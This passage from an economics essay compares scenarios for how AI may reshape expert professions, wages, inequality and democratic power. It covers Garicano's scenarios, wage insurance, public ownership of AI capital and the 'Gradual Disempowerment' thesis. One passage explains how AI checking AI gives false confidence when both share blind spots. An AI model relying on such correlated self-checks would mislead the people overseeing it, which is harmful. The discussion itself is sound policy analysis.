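| Do experts keep the decision? | Yes | No | Yes, at least on paper | No |
| Established experts | Gain pay and influence | Lose work, though some repair mistakes | Keep their pay while the rules last | Lose pay and influence |
| Newcomers | Gain if someone pays to train them | Find few ways in | Compete for licences | Need other work |
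| Clients | Can see more experts, at some cost | Pay little, but can't tell what they are getting | Pay more than they need to | Pay little if AI companies compete |
| Owners of AI | Sell tools to experts | Profit until they have to pay for the harm | Sell tools to experts | Could take most of the income |
| Quality of service | High | Low, with hidden faults | High | High |
| Inequality | Depends on how many people can become experts | Rises, because poorer clients get the worst service | Continues between professionals and everyone else | Rises sharply unless many people own capital |
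| Correcting errors | Works while experts stay in practice | Gets harder as experts leave | Gets harder if experts sign without checking | Depends on testing and rights of appeal |
| Observable sign | Experts with AI beat AI alone on the same cases | Audits find more serious errors after firms cut their checkers | AI alone does as well, but the law still requires a signature | Insurers cover AI's decisions without a signature |

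A country can have all four outcomes at once in different professions, and it can be hard to tell which outcome a single profession fits. If Mitchell Katz is right that AI could already replace a great many radiologists, American hospitals are paying for protected experts, but if his critics are right, radiology is still expert-led work.

### Dropping experts too soon, or keeping them too long

Autor hopes for expert-led work. Its gains will spread widely only if newcomers can enter these fields, either through paid training or because AI lets nurses and paralegals do more expert work. Otherwise, people who already have the skills will receive most of the benefit.

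Premature replacement happens when buyers drop the expert because AI's work looks good enough. They save money at first, but the harm may fall on someone else, as it did on the tenants in the story about AI-designed flats. Richer clients can still pay for a human expert, so the bad service goes mostly to people who can't. As experts retire or find other work, fewer people are left who can fix later mistakes.

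Protected experts do well, but their clients pay for a signature that adds nothing, and people who can't afford the fee go without help. Clients can at least appeal to a person, but if the experts stop examining what they sign, they lose their skill and appealing to them achieves little.

If work becomes machine-led, experts lose, and competition determines who gains. Suppose an expert charges $200 a case and AI can do the work equally well at a cost of $20. If many companies sell such systems, the price falls towards $20 and clients gain nearly all of the $180 difference. A company with the only good system could charge $190 and keep most of the gain. Clients also need a way to contest decisions, because a low average error rate doesn't help a person whose case went wrong.

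A society that doesn't know whether AI is reliable could trust it when it is unreliable, or insist on experts when AI would do as well. Suppose a serious error costs a client $10,000. Suppose also that if AI is unreliable, such errors occur in 1% of cases when an expert decides and 4% when AI does, and that if AI is reliable, they occur in 0.5% of cases either way. The full cost of a case is the price of the service plus the average harm from these errors.

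| | Expert decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI is unreliable | $300 | $420 |
| AI is reliable | $250 | $70 |

Dropping experts too soon costs $120 a case, and keeping them too long costs $180. On these numbers, society should let AI decide once it is more than 40% sure that AI is reliable. If a serious error costs $100,000, dropping experts too soon costs $2,820 a case, while keeping them too long still costs $180, so society should wait until it is more than 94% sure. Even that threshold is probably too low, because a legislature can abolish an unnecessary rule in a year, while rebuilding a profession takes more than a decade.

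### Garicano's four scenarios

*AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025) also describes four scenarios, but bases them on how much AI knows and whether it works alone or only advises. These scenarios show who gains within a profession.

| | AI works alone | AI only advises |
|---|---|---|
| AI has basic knowledge | Top experts gain and entry-level jobs vanish | Novices catch up with mid-level colleagues |
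| AI has expert knowledge | Most experts lose their jobs too | Novices come close to experts, whose advantage collapses |

Garicano uses the economist Sherwin Rosen's theory of superstars to explain why top experts gain. In Rosen's theory, a few people earn enormous amounts when ten mediocre performers can't replace a great one and technology lets the great one serve a whole market cheaply. AI could make a brilliant lawyer's judgement available that widely. Expert-led work could therefore make a profession much more unequal even while its average pay rises.

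If expert-level AI only advises, a scenario Garicano calls the "Great Compression", a person still makes the decision, but that person need not be an expert. A law that merely requires a human to approve AI's work therefore protects jobs without protecting expertise. To protect expertise, the law has to require that the human be qualified.

Garicano thinks managers largely choose whether AI works alone or advises workers. This is more convincing for basic AI than for expert-level AI, because once a system can do the whole job, a firm that uses it only as an adviser pays a salary that its competitors save. In September 2025 he judged that generative AI mostly had basic knowledge, but that no longer describes it well in fields such as programming and mathematics.

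### New expertise, or none that anyone will pay for

Autor and Thompson ask whether human work will remain scarce at all. In their hopeful scenario, people do new kinds of expert work that nobody can yet foresee. American statistical agencies did not recognise web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018. Yet the United States now has more than half as many people working in data science as in farming, fishing and forestry. Autor and Thompson reject the "lump of expertise fallacy", the belief that there is only so much new expertise to master. They also borrow Erik Brynjolfsson's example that if the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would still have had no penicillin or aircraft.

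History supports the idea that new work will appear, but it is much weaker evidence that people will do that work, because no earlier machine could learn a new occupation from examples. Even if people do, the gains may go to people other than those displaced. Displaced factory workers rarely became programmers, and Autor and Thompson doubt that radiologists whose skill AI surpasses will become AI researchers.

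They therefore propose wage insurance, which pays workers who lose a job and take a lower-paid one part of the difference. An American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade covered half the gap for a limited time, such as two years, up to a total cap. Eligible workers found jobs about three months sooner than comparable workers and earned roughly $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments. The programme paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue. But eligibility depended on age and previous earnings, so the results may not apply to a surgeon or a law partner, who could lose far more.

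Autor and Thompson would also spend public money on AI-based training simulators. They expect these to be most valuable for skills that AI can teach but not perform. Office work may involve few such skills, since a system that can explain a contract well can usually draft one.

In the bleaker scenario, AI does everything better and more cheaply than people, and human labour loses its scarcity value, though things like beachfront property keep theirs. Workers now receive about 60% of the value that rich economies produce, so most people would lose their main source of income. Autor and Thompson also worry about the loss of purpose and esteem, which fortunate people get from their jobs.

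*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models who would receive the income instead. In the model, production needs physical capital and thinking, and either people or AI can supply the thinking. As long as AI is only a tool, people keep a stable share of income. Once AI can do every essential task alone, thinking becomes plentiful and computers and robots become the scarce input. Their owners' share of income then rises towards 100%.

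Ownership of capital is far more concentrated than skill. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. Suppose the best-off tenth of people receive 30% of all wages and 90% of all income from capital. They would receive 54% of all income if wages made up 60% of it, 78% if wages fell to 20%, and 90% if wages disappeared.

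*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) points out that a fall in labour's share of output doesn't always make workers worse off. If output doubles while labour's share drops from 60% to 40%, workers' total pay still rises by a third. Falling pay is therefore a better sign of the bleak scenario than a falling share. The share still matters politically, because it affects how much power the owners of capital have over everyone else.

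### Would people still have a say?

Autor and Thompson fear that a democracy in which few people work "might not survive for long as a democracy". They think citizens can make claims on society partly because others see them as contributors. For much of their history, most democracies let only landowning men vote, and American lawmakers still impose punitive restrictions on working-age adults without jobs. If most people lived on public money, the political system might treat them all this way. Autor and Thompson think the crisis could come well before AI takes all the work, if labour's share of income fell steeply within a decade or two.

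In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this fear to the economy, government and culture. They argue that people influence these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need their work. Even a dictator needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so he has to keep enough of them content, and some can refuse an order. If a government gets its revenue from AI companies and uses AI for administration and security, it no longer needs those people, even if it still holds elections.

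In this argument, companies and ministries replace people to keep up with their rivals, even if AI never seeks power. Government can't easily compensate by taxing AI profits to support people who have lost their wages, because those people would then rely on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild version, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from a severe one, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

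Many of the people who can refuse an order are experts, such as trained officials, judges and officers. If they only sign what AI produces, they have given up much of their power to refuse, even if they keep their jobs.

The usual comparison is with states that live on oil revenue and so need little from their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, fairly rich countries whose citizens have little say in government. They fit the mild version of the argument much better than the severe one. Norway also has large oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This gives some support to the paper's advice to pass such taxes early, while governments still need their citizens.

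*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply, doubts that all of humanity would lose control. It argues that some people would still own capital after wages disappeared, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. People with money would continue to shape culture through what they choose to read and watch. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would also have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost power.

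If AI does what its owners want, as the reply assumes, then the reply makes a good case that somebody would remain in charge. But it accepts that power would probably end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials, and an unemployed lawyer would have about as little influence under them as if no one were in charge. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Millidge's point that wealth doesn't guarantee power when an economy is changing fast. England's landowners began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs, presumably in part because they owned land rather than factories. Growiec and colleagues' model suggests that people who want to avoid a similar loss should own computers and robots.

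### Who would own the machines?

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks ways of sharing AI's gains by how much control they give citizens. Universal basic income pays everyone cash and leaves the capital with its owners. A sovereign wealth fund lets the state own shares and vote on company decisions. Universal basic capital gives the shares to citizens themselves. In the option that gives citizens the most control, each could have a switch that turns off some machine, as a substitute for the ability to strike.

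Autor and Thompson favour basic capital because basic income needs continued political support, whereas shareholders own what produces their income. They would give people large stakes with voting rights and stop them from selling straight away to wealthy buyers. In the earlier example with no wages, giving everyone an equal stake in half of all capital would cut the top tenth's share of income from 90% to 50%. But if only newborns received shares, ownership would take decades to spread, too late for most people now in training.

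Trammell and Ho think the fear for basic income may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already supports many people who don't work, especially the elderly. This is encouraging but not conclusive. Most retired people once worked and most workers expect to retire, so they have reasons to support pensions that may not extend to supporting strangers for life. Growiec and colleagues find that basic income could also bring a lasting reduction in inequality if it were funded by capital taxes and grew with capital income, in which case the main difference between the two policies is control.

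A tax on profits would not keep experts in work. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows why in a model of competing firms. Suppose automating some tasks raises a firm's profit from $10 million to $12 million. After a 30% tax on profits, the firm keeps $8.4 million if it automates and $7 million if it doesn't, so it still automates. A charge on the automation itself would change the firm's decision if it exceeded the $2 million gain.

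Two current proposals would set aside shares for the public, but they differ greatly in who would control them. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published by US Senator Bernie Sanders's Senate office, proposes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, and the government would get votes and board seats that it could use to block harmful decisions. This would make it harder for a few owners to control AI, but it would also give more power to the state, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

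Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might finance large donations or direct payments to particular groups. Anthropic owns the fund entirely, so on Trammell and Ho's scale it is close to philanthropy, which gives citizens no control.

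Autor and Thompson admit that their proposals would not help most of the world's workers, who live outside the rich countries. A country can tax or share out only what is within its jurisdiction. In Growiec and colleagues' model, income that goes to foreign owners of AI is lost to a country's people, just as it would be if the AI owned itself.

### What could move a society from one outcome to another?

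Faster AI progress makes machine-led work possible sooner, but institutions may not keep up. If laws and habits change as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a sudden gain in reliability would leave many fields with protected experts for years. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and firms stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. If AI then improves more slowly than expected, the result is premature replacement.

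The cost of checking AI's work matters as much as AI's ability. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe automation getting exponentially cheaper while checking stays limited by human time. If checking falls behind, they expect a "Hollow Economy", with enormous output that people no longer really direct. If it keeps pace, they expect an "Augmented Economy", in which one person could do the work of a start-up.

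Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when the systems share blind spots. Suppose one system gets 2% of cases wrong and a second misses a tenth of those errors, so that mistakes get through in 0.2% of cases. If half of the errors lie in shared blind spots, the second system misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, and the figure rises to 1.1%. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, avoids this problem because it follows fixed rules, but most professions have nothing like it.

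Licensing reform that drops the requirement for an expert can give people cheaper service of the same quality in place of experts whom licensing protected, but only where AI is reliable enough to work alone. Elsewhere, it replaces experts too soon. Regulators can reduce this risk by dropping the requirement for one type of case at a time. For example, a European clearance lets Vara's software report mammograms on its own only when they are clearly normal. Regulators can also let nurses do more with AI's help, which keeps a trained person involved.

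Regulators would have to compare AI alone with experts using AI on the same cases to tell which situation they are in, and repeat the comparison as models improve. Experts' pay is a poor substitute for this comparison because it can rise until shortly before it collapses. Wages follow the same pattern in a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh.

Paying for training keeps expert-led work possible while it is uncertain whether AI will devalue expertise or strengthen it. In the simplified law firm with much better AI, a subsidy of about $140,000 was enough to keep one associate's training going. If lacking that expert later would cost society $1 million, the subsidy is worth paying as long as the chance of still needing the expert is above about 14%.
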